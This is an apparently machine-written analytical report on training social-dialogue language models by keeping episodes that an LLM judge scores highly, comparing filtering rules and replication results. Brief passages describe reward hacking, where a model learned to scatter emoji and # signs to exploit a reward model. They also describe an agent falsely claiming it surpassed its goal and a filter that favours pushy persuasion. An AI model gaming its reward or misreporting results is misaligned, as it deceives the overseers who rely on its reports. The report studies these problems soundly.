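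*SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) got a much better result from a judge by using games whose rules determine who won. Ten models played 22 games, including Werewolf, in which some players have secret roles, and a bargaining game. The judge, a separate model called Qwen3.8-27B, then read each transcript and scored every player on the seven SOTOPIA dimensions. In 92.5% of 15,501 pairs of players who had finished the same game with different results, the player who did better also had the higher average score, with tied scores counting as half.

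But the transcript showed the outcome, so the judge could often read who had won and score accordingly. The test therefore gives little evidence about whether the judge could have worked out the winner from the conversation. The figure also uses the average of all seven dimensions, and He and colleagues give no separate figure for the goal score. Agreement was still 81.0% when goal completion was left out. This may be because players who win also behave more believably and learn more, or because a judge that knows who won rates everything the winner did more favorably.

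Still, in many social tasks, as in these games, the transcript contains the outcome. If Mia says "All right, I'll come", the result from *SOCIALGYM* suggests that a modern judge will usually detect her agreement. Judging is harder when she says "maybe", or when Sam's goal was for her to forgive him.

### The same model can score 8.31 or 4.79

A goal score can mean little on its own, even when the judge ranks conversations well. *SOTOPIA-RL* (Yu et al.) used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model and reported an average goal score of 8.31 across all scenarios, with GPT-4o as the judge. *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents* (Gong, Xu et al., 2026) tested the published version of that model with DeepSeek-v4-pro as the judge. The model scored 4.79, and 3.00 on the hard tasks.

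The change of judge may not account for the whole difference of 3.5 points, because the partner changed as well. Gong, Xu and colleagues used Qwen3.5-4B as the partner, a small model that came out after Yu and colleagues had published their results. It may have agreed less readily or been less able to sustain a conversation. Changing the partner also changed the conversations, so the two judges scored different material. Settings such as how randomly each model chooses its words may have differed too.

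The same study includes a better test of the judge's effect. It trained Qwen3.5-4B in several ways, including with its own method, TACT, in which a larger model suggests revisions to the small model's replies. Three judges then each scored the same conversations. Each cell gives the average goal score on all 450 tasks, followed by the average on the 70 hard ones.

| Version of Qwen3.5-4B | DeepSeek-v4-pro | Kimi K2.6 | GLM-5.2 |
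|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 4.33 / 3.46 | 3.08 / 2.40 | 4.24 / 3.64 |
| Untrained, but told to be concise | 4.69 / 3.86 | 3.34 / 2.69 | 4.40 / 3.56 |
| Trained on a larger model's feedback | 4.96 / 3.69 | 3.64 / 2.53 | 4.77 / 3.43 |
| Trained with TACT | 5.61 / 4.37 | 4.19 / 3.17 | 5.25 / 4.31 |

On the full set, Kimi K2.6 scored the same conversations 1.2 to 1.4 points lower than DeepSeek-v4-pro did. Changing the partner had a smaller effect. With DeepSeek-v4-pro as the judge, replacing the Qwen partner with Llama-3.1-8B raised the untrained model's score from 4.33 to 4.99 but left the concise version's almost unchanged. These tests did not include GPT-4o as a judge or a large model as a partner, so they can't show how much of the 3.5 points comes from the judge and how much from the partner. Finding out would require having GPT-4o and DeepSeek-v4-pro score the same conversations.

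The judges agreed more on rankings than on scores. On the full set, all three put the four versions in the same order, which is encouraging because the method mainly depends on identifying the better attempts. On the hard tasks, they agreed only on which version was best. Training on the larger model's feedback raised the untrained model's score by 0.23 points when DeepSeek-v4-pro was the judge and lowered it by 0.21 when GLM-5.2 was. With only 70 tasks, differences this small could be noise. But these are averages, and a filter has to rank individual episodes, so a single judge's score for a conversation determines whether the model trains on it.

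## Rules for choosing which dialogues to keep

Sam's score of 9 affects the model only if a filtering rule keeps his episode. Researchers use three kinds of rule. A fixed threshold keeps every episode that scores above a certain number, such as 8. A ranking rule compares episodes of the same task and keeps the best few, whatever their scores. A rubric lists conditions for success, and the judge passes each episode that meets them.

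Sam's episode would clear a threshold of 8. It would also be kept under a rule that selects the top two of ten attempts at the same task, unless two other attempts scored higher. But it could fail a rubric that requires Sam to be honest about the cost of the trip.

### From Atari games to language models

Oh, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Imitation Learning*, had a program learn Atari video games by copying its own best play. In one game, Montezuma's Revenge, the player must pick up a key before opening a door. A standard learning program often picked up the key by chance but did not learn to do it reliably. Oh and colleagues stored the program's past play and trained it on each stored action with the loss

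−log π(a | s) · max(R − V(s), 0)

Here R is the reward that followed the action, and V(s) is the program's estimate of the reward from situation s. If the estimate was 40 points and the reward was 100, the action gets a weight of 60. If the reward was only 30, the weight is zero and the program learns nothing from that action. Because the threshold V(s) depends on the situation, a modest result in a difficult position can still count as a success. With this change the program quickly learned to fetch the key. Oh and colleagues warn that the same method can hurt when a small reward nearby distracts from a larger one further away.

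Two methods from 2023 applied the idea to language models. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) used a ranking rule. A language model wrote K replies to each prompt, a reward model scored them, and the language model trained on the highest-scoring one. The process was then repeated with the improved model.

In *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) used a score threshold that rises during training. Their model translated each sentence many times and trained on the translations that scored above the threshold. They then raised the threshold and trained the model again on the smaller, better set that remained. The thresholds were 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each increase improved the average score on all three translation datasets.

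### Why a fixed threshold favours easy tasks

Wang and colleagues tried ReST's approach before settling on their own. They found that it needed careful tuning, improved results only marginally and did not work well across tasks of different difficulty. They give no figures for these early experiments, but simple arithmetic shows what probably went wrong.

Suppose goal scores average 8 on an easy task (the weekend trip) and 4 on a hard one (the antique chair), and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. A threshold of 7.5 keeps 60% of the easy episodes and 4% of the hard ones, a ratio of 15 to 1. Raising the threshold to 9 keeps 31% and 0.6%, a ratio of 50 to 1. A higher threshold therefore shifts the training data toward tasks the model could already do.

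Dong and colleagues considered a similar rule that would take the highest-scoring replies from all prompts together. They decided against it because their reward model was trained on comparisons between replies to the same prompt, so its scores weren't comparable across prompts. This objection applies less to the goal score, which is supposed to mean the same thing in every task, but differences in task difficulty are still a problem.

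Ranking within a task also cancels any error that shifts the scores of all its episodes equally. Dong and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to their rewards and, in one version, also shifting the rewards for all replies to about a fifth of the prompts. RAFT still performed well, while PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learned more slowly and ended with a lower true reward.

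Neither kind of rule distinguishes skill from luck. Gulcehre and colleagues warn that a threshold can favour actions with highly variable results if the environment is partly random. They could set this problem aside for translation, because nothing random happens between the model's output and its score. The problem does apply to Sam, because the same argument may persuade Mia in one simulation and annoy her in another.

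For example, suppose a patient approach always earns Sam a 7, while a pushy one earns a 10 one time in five and a 2 otherwise, averaging 3.6. A threshold of 8 would keep only pushy episodes. If Sam tried each approach five times and a ranking rule kept the top two of the ten episodes, pushy ones would still fill nearly half of the places on average. Under either rule, a model trained on the kept episodes would learn to be pushy more often than the average scores justify.

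### The two rules in SOTOPIA-π

Wang and colleagues use a different ranking rule for each source of dialogue. For behaviour cloning, they rank the ten goal scores of each role separately and always keep the top two, so every task contributes something. They then go down the remaining ranks and compare each role's score with a threshold, the smaller of the task average and the average across all tasks. They keep the pair at a given rank only if both scores are above their thresholds.

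In this invented example, the average for all tasks is 6.0. Agent 1 averages 5.7 on this task and agent 2 averages 5.0, so those are their thresholds.

| Rank | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8 | Keep both automatically |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | Keep both automatically |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | Keep both |
| 4 | 7 | 6 | Keep both |
| 5 | 6 | 4 | Discard both, because agent 2 is below 5.0 |
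| 6 | 6 | 4 | Discard both, because agent 2 is below 5.0 |
| 7 | 5 | 4 | Discard both |
| 8 | 4 | 3 | Discard both |
| 9 | 3 | 3 | Discard both |
| 10 | 2 | 3 | Discard both |

The rule keeps 8 of the 20 records, where a record is one agent's side of one episode. Agent 1 loses two episodes that scored above its threshold because agent 2 scored lower at the same ranks. The rule yields equal amounts of data from both roles, as Wang and colleagues wanted.

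The two scores in each row usually come from different conversations. For example, agent 2 might have scored a 3 in agent 1's third-best episode. So despite its wording, the rule that "both agents must pass" doesn't select conversations that went well for both agents.

Using the smaller average makes the rule lenient for both hard and easy tasks. On a hard task, the task's own average is lower, so the threshold falls. On an easy task, the average for all tasks is lower, so the threshold stays at 6.0 even if nearly every episode scores above it. If neither agent ever scored below 7, all 20 records would be kept. Hard tasks always contribute some training data, but easy tasks can contribute up to five times as much.

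The rule for self-reinforcement is simpler and treats tasks more equally. It keeps the top 20% of each task's episodes. In the example, it keeps agent 1's scores of 9 and 8 and agent 2's two scores of 8. With 100 tasks, this gives about 400 records, or at most 4,000 training examples, since a character has no more than ten turns.

This rule has no minimum score, so it can keep failed dialogues. If the small model tries to buy the antique chair ten times and never scores above 3, its two best failures still become examples to copy. This can happen with a weak model, and Mistral-7B averaged only 3.84 on the hard test tasks before training. Another weakness is that several episodes will often tie for second place, because scores are whole numbers, and Wang and colleagues don't explain how they chose between them.

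A combined rule could fix some of this by ranking episodes within each task and then dropping any that score below a low fixed minimum. Some tasks would then contribute no episodes, but a model probably learns little about haggling from its own failed attempts.

### Passing a rubric

The Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI used rubric filtering to prepare training data for Kimi K2, a model it released in July 2025. According to Kimi's page introducing the model, agents use software tools to carry out tasks for simulated users over several turns. Each task has a rubric that sets out what counts as success, how the agent should use its tools and what to check along the way. A judge model checks the result against the rubric. Moonshot kept only the conversations that met the success criteria and used them for supervised finetuning.

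Moonshot, a major laboratory, used the same basic method as *SOTOPIA-π* in its pipeline. This is weaker evidence that the method works for social goals, because a simulated user who wants help has no conflicting private goal, and it is easier to check whether an agent changed the right calendar entry than whether Mia has forgiven Sam. Where realism was crucial, particularly in programming, Moonshot also ran real code and used the test results.

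Rubric filtering remains in use for agents that operate software. The judge in *Simulate to Generalize* (2026) checks nine requirements, including whether the agent consulted the documentation, had a sensible strategy and completed the task, and then outputs yes or no. The researchers had to rewrite the judge's instructions for a second software environment because its agents acted and signalled completion differently. Social tasks vary even more. The condition "Mia agrees to come" can't be used to judge an apology, for example, so each task would need at least some conditions of its own. If GPT-4 wrote them, some would be faulty, like the mixed-up goals in the task about the angry friend.

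A rubric can still check how a character reaches a goal, which a goal score cannot. A rubric for Sam could require that Mia clearly agrees to come, that he tells the truth about the cost, and that he drops an argument once she has rejected it. An episode in which he nags her into agreeing would then fail.

*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) uses another rule that would suit social tasks. Its reviewer reads complete transcripts of agents working at a computer's command line and marks each one KEEP or DROP. The reviewer must not treat an agent's reasoning and plans as evidence that it did anything, and must check them against the agent's actions and what happened next. Under this rule, the reviewer would disregard Hendrick's announcement that his benefits had surpassed his original goal, because the charity still received $300, not $500.

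Rubrics still don't account for differences in task difficulty. Like a fixed threshold, a rubric might pass all ten attempts at an easy task and none at a hard one. Without an added score, it also makes no distinction between a conversation that barely passes and an excellent one.

### What finetuning on the kept turns optimises

Written as a loss to minimise, the finetuning objective is

L(θ) = −Σ log π(aₜ | hₜ), summed over all kept turns.

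Here θ is the model's parameters, aₜ is the action on turn t, and hₜ is the history before it. If the model gives Sam's actual reply a probability of 1/2, that turn adds 0.69 to the loss, compared with 4.6 for a probability of 1/100. Training therefore changes the model most where it gives a kept reply a low probability.

This is the same as a simple form of reinforcement learning called the policy gradient, which tries to maximise J(θ), the average reward R of the episodes that the model produces. The direction in which to change the parameters is

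∇J(θ) = E[ R · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) ]

where E is the average over episodes and ∇ is the direction of steepest increase. With rewards of 1 and 0, the discarded episodes drop out of the sum, and with N episodes the estimate becomes

∇J(θ) ≈ (1/N) Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ), summed over all kept turns, = −(1/N) ∇L(θ)

A small step that lowers the finetuning loss also raises the average reward. For this reason, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) call RAFT "arguably the most basic RL algorithm" for language models in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*.

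Filtering effectively gives a dialogue a reward of 1 if it is kept for training and 0 if it is dropped. With a threshold of 8, training raises the model's chance of scoring above 8, but a 9 and a 10 count equally, and so do a 0 and a 7. With a ranking rule, the reward also depends on the other nine attempts, so the same conversation could be kept in one batch and dropped in another.

The two methods match exactly only if the current model produced the episodes. In self-reinforcement, this holds only for the first step, because that step changes the model. Wang and colleagues went through the data up to 20 times, but for self-reinforcement they used the model from after the fifth pass. The condition never holds in behaviour cloning, because GPT-4 produced the episodes.

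*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives a weaker result that still applies in such cases. Write μ for the model that produced the episodes, and π and μ for the probabilities that the two models give to a whole episode. Then

J(θ) = E_μ[ (π/μ) · R ] ≥ E_μ[ R · (1 + log(π/μ)) ] = E_μ[ R · log π ] + a constant

The first step gives more weight to episodes that the trained model is more likely than μ to produce. The second uses the inequality u ≥ 1 + log u. The right side is then the finetuning objective, so training raises a lower bound on the average reward. The bound is tight only when the two models behave alike, so it is loose when a small model starts to imitate GPT-4. The proof also assumes that the trained model never does anything that μ could not have done.

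Applying the weights π/μ during training can correct for the mismatch, with a cap on the weights so that no single example dominates. Xiong and colleagues tested this in mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 23.6% on three tests before training, 52.3% after ordinary RAFT and 56.1% with the correction. GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning method that also uses wrong answers, reached 56.3%. Training only on successes was nearly as good, at least where the judge was reliable, but the model's answers quickly became less varied and GRPO eventually scored higher.

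Ignoring failures also makes training more stable, as *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains. Training on a negative reward makes a reply less likely, and this can continue forever because the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit. With only positive examples, the model can do no better than give every kept reply a probability of 1. In mathematics, Xiong and colleagues matched GRPO with a method that skipped every problem on which the sampled answers were all right or all wrong. This suggests skipping social tasks on which all ten attempts scored about the same, since the ranking there is mostly noise.

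### How much selection can improve the data

Even with a perfect judge, filtering can only keep episodes that were generated. If scores on a task follow a bell curve, the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean and the second best is 1.00 above it, so keeping the top two raises the average score by about 1.27 standard deviations. In the worked example, agent 1's scores have a standard deviation of 2.2 points, and its top two average 8.5, which is 2.8 points above its mean. Behaviour cloning kept four of ten in that example. This gives the model twice as much data, but under the same bell curve the top four are on average only 0.89 standard deviations above the mean.

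The true improvement is smaller because the judge makes mistakes. Suppose judge scores and true quality are jointly normal, meaning each follows a bell curve and any relationship between them is linear. If their correlation is ρ, an episode the judge scores one standard deviation above average is on average only ρ standard deviations above average in true quality. Keeping the top two of ten episodes then improves true quality by 1.27ρ standard deviations on average.

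| Correlation with true quality | Rise in judge score | Rise in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| 0.76 | 1.27 | 0.97 |
| 0.58 | 1.27 | 0.74 |

The last two rows use correlations between GPT-4's goal scores and human ratings. If agent 1's true quality varied as much as its scores, the kept episodes would be 2.1 or 1.6 points better than its average episode. The filter would still help, but by less than the 2.8 points that GPT-4's scores would indicate.

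These figures are illustrative and probably too optimistic. The filter needs a judge that can rank attempts at the same task, but published correlations pool episodes from many tasks. The judge and the human raters agree partly because both give low scores on hard tasks, which doesn't help in choosing between ten attempts at one task. If differences between tasks accounted for 40% of the variation in both sets of scores, and the judge and the raters agreed perfectly on those differences, an overall correlation of 0.76 would mean only 0.60 within a task, and 0.58 would mean 0.30. The gains in true quality would then fall to 0.76 and 0.38 standard deviations. Nobody has reported the correlation within tasks, although researchers could measure it by having people rate all ten attempts at a few tasks.

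Selection can also amplify a specific weakness in the judge. In an early version of the RAFT experiment, the reward model scored replies too highly if they contained emoji or the # sign, and the model being trained soon began to put them in random places. Dong and colleagues noticed because the kept replies had become less varied, and they cleaned or deleted the affected ones. Researchers can catch some of these problems by reading the kept data before they train on it, but a judge's slight bias towards long, warm speeches is harder to spot than stray emoji.

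More attempts bring diminishing returns. Keeping the top two of ten conversations would raise the average judge score by 1.27 standard deviations. Keeping the top two of 100 would raise it by about 2.3, less than double the gain for ten times as many conversations. Dong and colleagues found a similar pattern. Their model's average reward was 0.77 before RAFT, and 2.18, 2.25 and 2.33 after training with 8, 16 and 32 replies per prompt.

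Selection also has a limited effect on what the data contains, because a filter can only keep conversations the model produces. If the filter keeps one fifth of all episodes, no kind of conversation can become more than five times as common. If Sam asks Mia in one out of 500 episodes what is really keeping her at home, he will ask in at most one out of 100 kept episodes, even if the question works every time.

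The usual measure of such a change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average natural logarithm of how much more common each kept conversation has become. If the filter keeps a fraction q of the conversations, the divergence is at most log(1/q). For 20%, that is log 5, or 1.61 nats, about as much information as the answers to 2.3 yes-or-no questions, spread over a whole conversation. A second round, with new conversations from the improved model, could add as much again, which is one reason RAFT and ReST repeat the process.

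The limit applies to the kept data, not to the trained model. A model trained many times on the same few hundred records can memorise their phrasing and change more than the filter alone would suggest. In behaviour cloning, the limit also covers only the difference between the kept episodes and GPT-4's usual conversations. Mistral-7B starts out much further from those conversations than the kept episodes are, so it would learn a great deal from copying GPT-4 even if the filter kept everything.

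## Whether training on the kept dialogues improves the model

In the original experiment, training on the kept dialogues raised a small model from well below GPT-3.5 to the level of GPT-4, according to the judge. People who read a sample of the conversations saw a smaller improvement. Nobody knows how much of the improvement came from the filter, because copying GPT-4's dialogues without filtering them might have helped just as much.

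### The founding experiment

Wang and colleagues finetuned Mistral-7B with QLoRA, which saves memory by freezing the model's own parameters and training a small set of added ones. They made one version by self-reinforcement (SR), one by behaviour cloning (BC) from GPT-4, and one by BC followed by a round of SR. Each version then played one character in the SOTOPIA test tasks, with GPT-3.5 playing the other.

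The judge, GPT-4, scored two episodes for each of the 90 scenarios and ten for each of the 14 hard ones. Human ratings cost more, so people rated only two episodes per hard scenario, or 28 for each model. All figures below are average goal scores.

| Model | Judge, all scenarios (180 episodes) | Judge, hard scenarios (140) | Judge, sample of hard scenarios (28) | People, same sample | People, rating the GPT-3.5 partner |
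|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, untrained | 5.07 | 3.84 | 3.25 | 2.89 | 2.98 |
| SR | 5.83 | 4.12 | 3.96 | 3.32 | 4.13 |
| BC | 7.27 | 5.25 | 4.82 | 3.55 | 4.86 |
| BC, then SR | 7.62 | 5.34 | 5.71 | 4.29 | 5.55 |
| SR, then BC | – | – | 3.92 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.45 | 4.39 | 4.21 | 4.08 | 4.08 |
| GPT-4 | 7.62 | 5.92 | 5.89 | 5.25 | 3.64 |

On all scenarios, behaviour cloning on GPT-4's dialogues raised the judge's score by 2.20 points, nearly three times the 0.76-point gain from self-reinforcement on the model's own dialogues.

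The result on hard scenarios depends on the sample. Wang and colleagues report that their best model nearly matches GPT-4 there, scoring 5.71 against 5.89, but those figures come from 28 episodes. Over 140 episodes, the scores are 5.34 and 5.92. The gain from the last training step, self-reinforcement after behaviour cloning (BC), changes even more, from 0.89 points in the small sample to 0.09 in the large one. By chance, the BC model scored low in the small sample and the final model scored high. People rated only the small sample, so their scores probably overstate the benefit of self-reinforcement.

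The last Mistral row is also strange, because the model that went through self-reinforcement first and then copied GPT-4 scored 3.92, no better than self-reinforcement alone and 0.9 points below behaviour cloning alone. Wang and colleagues don't explain this. Self-reinforcement may have made the model harder to teach, or results may vary a lot between training runs. They report only one result for each version, so we can't tell which, and differences of less than a point are weak evidence.

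### How sure the human ratings are

Wang and colleagues tested whether the differences in human ratings were statistically significant by comparing the final model with each of the others on the same scenarios. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good, and researchers usually call a difference significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The intervals in the last column were calculated for this report from the paper's t-values, which are consistent with a test on 14 pairs, one for each hard scenario.

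| BC, then SR, compared with | Difference in human goal score | p-value | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, untrained | +1.40 | 0.059 | −0.1 to 2.9 |
| SR | +0.97 | 0.209 | −0.6 to 2.6 |
| BC | +0.74 | 0.490 | −1.5 to 3.0 |
| GPT-4 | −0.96 | 0.213 | −2.5 to 0.6 |

The gain over the untrained model just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. It is probably real, since the judge's scores showed a large gain on many more episodes, but its size is very uncertain. The comparison with behaviour cloning is nearly uninformative, because the last step could have raised the human score by three points or lowered it by one and a half. GPT-4's lead of almost a point is also too uncertain to show whether the small model caught up.

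Training improved people's ratings of the model most clearly on dimensions that the filter ignored. Compared with the untrained model, the final one gained 2.05 points for believability (p = 0.019), 1.91 for the relationship (p < 0.001) and 1.11 for social rules (p = 0.004). The evidence of improvement is weaker for goal completion, the only dimension used to select the training dialogues.

Training the model raised its partner's goal score more than its own. Human raters gave the partner, GPT-3.5, a score of 2.98 when it talked to the untrained Mistral-7B and 5.55 when it talked to the final version, a rise of 2.57 points, although GPT-3.5 itself had not changed. The final model's own score rose by only 1.40. Self-reinforcement and behaviour cloning, each used alone, also raised the partner's score more than the model's.

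One likely reason is that the untrained model often barely took part. In a task about a plan to injure someone, Wang and colleagues counted a model as engaged if the episode lasted more than four turns and the model did nothing on less than half of its own turns. The untrained Mistral-7B was engaged in 22% of episodes as either character, while GPT-4 was engaged in 100% as one character and 89% as the other. This is only one task with nine episodes per character, but a model that falls silent or ends the conversation early makes it hard for either side to achieve its goals. The trained model may also have given in more easily.

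### General knowledge

Finetuning on a narrow kind of text can make a model worse at other tasks. To check for this, Wang and colleagues tested each version on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

| Model | MMLU score (%) |
|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, untrained | 49.21 |
| SR | 43.46 |
| BC | 47.48 |
| BC, then SR | 48.57 |

The researchers conclude that the method preserves the model's ability to answer questions, and suggest that social skill and question answering may be largely separate. The final model did mostly keep that ability, losing 0.6 points, but the model trained with self-reinforcement alone lost 5.75 points. Random guessing among four answers would score 25%, so the self-reinforcement model lost about a quarter of its advantage over guessing.

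Some of the loss may come from the format of the answers rather than from forgotten knowledge. If a reply contained no answer letter, the researchers filled in a random one, so a model used to writing social actions in a fixed format could lose marks on questions it was able to answer. It is also unclear why self-reinforcement harmed the original model but did no harm after behaviour cloning. Perhaps the original model's best dialogues were still poor, and training on poor text damages a model more than training on GPT-4's. With one run of each, the difference could also be chance.

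### Later attempts with stronger models

Mistral-7B was a weak model even in 2024. Researchers have since repeated both halves of the method on stronger models, usually as a baseline for more ambitious methods, and the results were much less impressive.

Each cell in the first table gives the goal score before and after a small model was trained on a larger model's dialogues.

| Study | Model in training | Model it copied | Test partner | All scenarios | Hard scenarios |
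|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Mistral-7B | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 5.07 → 7.27 | 3.84 → 5.25 |
| Ma and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4-turbo | A copy of itself | 7.24 → 7.81 | 4.94 → 6.51 |
| Ma and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4-turbo | GPT-4o | 7.70 → 7.53 | 6.17 → 5.71 |
| Ma and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4-turbo | GPT-4o-mini | 7.19 → 7.18 | 5.03 → 4.43 |
| Gong, Xu and colleagues | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-27B | Untrained Qwen3.5-4B | 4.33 → 4.84 | 3.46 → 3.76 |

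The Llama model improved only when it talked to itself. With other partners, its score stayed about the same on the full set and fell by roughly half a point on the hard tasks. This fits Ma and colleagues' finding that imitation had made the model easier to persuade. Two agreeable speakers will usually reach a deal, but an agreeable speaker with a firmer partner will make most of the concessions. The Llama model also had less to learn, because before training it scored 7.70 with GPT-4o as its partner, only 0.22 below the expert it would imitate.

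Gong, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a stricter judge than the other experiments did, so their gain is larger than it looks by comparison, but most of it may come from style. Telling the untrained model to be concise raised its score across all scenarios by 0.36 points, about 70% of the gain from training on the larger model's dialogues. On the hard scenarios, the model scored slightly higher with the instruction than with the training (3.86 against 3.76).

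The second table covers training on a model's own best episodes.

| Study | Starting point | Test partner | All scenarios | Hard scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Untrained Mistral-7B | GPT-3.5 | 5.07 → 5.83 | 3.84 → 4.12 |
| Wang and colleagues | Mistral-7B after BC | GPT-3.5 | 7.27 → 7.62 | 5.25 → 5.34 |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B after BC | The BC model | 7.80 → 7.36 | 6.76 → 6.84 |
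| Ma and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B after BC | A copy of itself | 7.81 → 7.76 | 6.51 → 6.36 |
| Ma and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B after BC | GPT-4o | 7.53 → 7.65 | 5.71 → 5.61 |
| Ma and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B after BC | GPT-4o-mini | 7.18 → 7.18 | 4.43 → 4.69 |

Yu and colleagues reran the two-step recipe from *SOTOPIA-π* on Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4o as the expert and the judge. Self-reinforcement made almost no difference on the hard scenarios and lowered the score on the full set by 0.44 points. The comparison slightly favours behaviour cloning, because the behaviour-cloned model was the partner in every test and so was tested against itself. The same condition inflated the score of Ma's Llama model. The table of human ratings doesn't include the model trained with behaviour cloning alone, so it can't show whether self-reinforcement helped.

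Ma and colleagues chose episodes more carefully, but finetuning their BC model on them still had no visible effect. They took conversations in which the model had scored below 7, had GPT-4o find the turn where it went wrong, and replayed each conversation from that point five times. They kept the best of the five if it beat the original, which gave them about 1,000 improved episodes. This method should have avoided two weaknesses of the original self-reinforcement rule, because it skipped tasks that the model already did well and kept an episode only if it was better than the failure it replaced.

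Across the five rows that start from a BC model, the average change is zero on the full set of scenarios and 0.04 points on the hard ones. None of these studies gives a margin of error for the changes. As a rough guide, in tests by Gong, Xu and colleagues, the 95% interval for the difference between two models was about 0.3 points either way on 450 tasks, and between 0.6 and 1.0 on the 70 hard ones. By that standard, most of the changes in the table are indistinguishable from zero. Small real gains could have gone undetected, but a gain as large as the 0.74 points that people saw in the founding experiment should have shown up on the full sets.

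### Imitation, the filter or the format

A model may improve after training on high-scoring GPT-4 dialogues for any of three reasons. It may learn GPT-4's way of talking, which any sample of GPT-4's dialogues would teach it. The filter may help by selecting GPT-4's better dialogues. Or the model may simply learn to produce a valid action in the required format and to keep a conversation going.

Separating the first two requires a control model trained on the same number of dialogues chosen at random. For the founding experiment, the comparison would use the judge's scores on all scenarios, where the untrained model scored 5.07.

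| Source of the dialogues | Chosen at random | Chosen by goal score |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Not reported | 5.83 |
| GPT-4 | Not reported | 7.27 |

*SOTOPIA-π* has nothing in the middle column, and Yu and colleagues, Ma and colleagues and Gong, Xu and colleagues don't compare filtered with unfiltered dialogues either. The missing results matter less for self-reinforcement, because theory predicts roughly what would happen. If a model takes one small training step on a random sample of its own output, the average change is

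E[∇ log π(a | s)] = Σ π(a | s) · ∇π(a | s) / π(a | s) = ∇ Σ π(a | s) = ∇1 = 0

where the sums run over all possible actions. The probabilities of all actions always add up to 1, so the pushes toward different actions cancel out. A model can't improve on average by copying itself indiscriminately. Something has to favour some of its dialogues over others, and in self-reinforcement that is mainly the filter.

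The argument is not conclusive. Like the match with the policy gradient, it covers only the first step of training. Also, if the researchers sampled the dialogues with settings that favour likely words, as is common, training on them would make the model more predictable, which may help it stick to a format. But the gain of 0.76 points for the untrained Mistral-7B is the best evidence in any of these studies that filtering by goal score is useful.

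Filtering may have helped simply by removing episodes in which the model stopped responding or left too early, since these usually get a low goal score. A model that often did this would improve a lot by learning not to, without getting any better at persuading or negotiating. This would also explain why filtering did so little for models that had already been through behaviour cloning. They had learned to hold a conversation from GPT-4's examples, so there were few broken dialogues left to remove. An experiment could test this by training on every episode in which the model stayed engaged, whatever its goal score. If the model improved just as much, then selecting by the judge's goal scores added no further benefit.

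Most of the improvement from behaviour cloning probably came from imitating GPT-4 rather than from filtering the dialogues. GPT-4 averages a goal score of 8.60 when it talks to itself on the SOTOPIA test tasks. If the training tasks were about as hard, keeping only dialogues that scored 10 would have raised the dialogues' average by just 1.4 points, and the actual filter was much more lenient. Mistral-7B, by contrast, started 2.55 points below GPT-4 in the tests.

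The later studies support this. After behaviour cloning, three models reached almost the same score when talking to themselves. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 7.81 and a newer version of Mistral-7B averaged 7.89 in Ma and colleagues' tests, and Qwen2.5-7B averaged 7.80 in Yu and colleagues'. The experts, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o, averaged 8.18 and 7.90. The students' scores seem to depend more on which expert they copied than on which model was trained. Neither team describes filtering the expert's dialogues by goal score, so a model may not need filtered data to score close to the expert. This evidence is only suggestive, because Yu and colleagues also say their behaviour cloning is the same as in *SOTOPIA-π*, which did use a filter.

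The closest example of unfiltered imitation is the baseline in Gong, Xu and colleagues' paper. They tried to collect one dialogue for each of 1,129 task setups, with the 27-billion-parameter model playing the character to be copied. Collection failed for 173 setups, so they trained on the remaining 956 dialogues, and their appendix describes no selection by goal score. The student's score rose from 4.33 to 4.84. So a model can gain from a stronger model's dialogues without a goal filter, although the intervals for the two scores overlap (3.90 to 4.77 and 4.36 to 5.32). Without a filtered version of the same data, we can't tell whether a filter would have increased the gain.

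The effect of learning the format is the hardest to isolate. Newer models are generally better at following format instructions, so if Mistral-7B gained mainly by learning the format, the gains should shrink with newer models. They did shrink, but newer small models are also closer to their experts in other ways, so the gains would also shrink if they came from imitating the experts. A direct test would be to make the untrained model retry after every invalid action until its output is in the right format, and see how much of the gap closes.

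The missing control would have required only one more training run, on a random selection of GPT-4's dialogues, and one more round of tests. Wang and colleagues had already generated and scored the dialogues they discarded. If the model trained on the random selection had also scored about 7.27, filtering by goal score would have contributed nothing to behaviour cloning, and anyone repeating the method could save the cost of the judge.

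The founding experiment supports the claim that the whole procedure improved a weak model, but not the narrower claim that high-scoring dialogues are better to copy than ordinary ones by the same expert, which the third premise needs. For a model that can already hold a conversation, the later results suggest that finetuning on its best episodes does little or nothing. But when Ma and colleagues trained the Llama model on the same improved episodes together with the failures they replaced, its score rose from 7.81 to 8.56 when talking with itself and from 7.53 to 8.13 when talking with GPT-4o.

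## Crediting single utterances for the outcome of a dialogue

The third premise is that high-scoring episodes contain behaviour worth copying. Suppose Sam speaks five times in an episode that earns him a 9. He invites Mia on the trip, and she says she has commitments. He says sharing the costs will make it cheaper, and she answers that money isn't the problem. He asks what is keeping her at home, and she explains that nobody can feed her two cats. He offers to have his sister feed them, and Mia agrees to come. Finally, he says he'll pick her up at nine.

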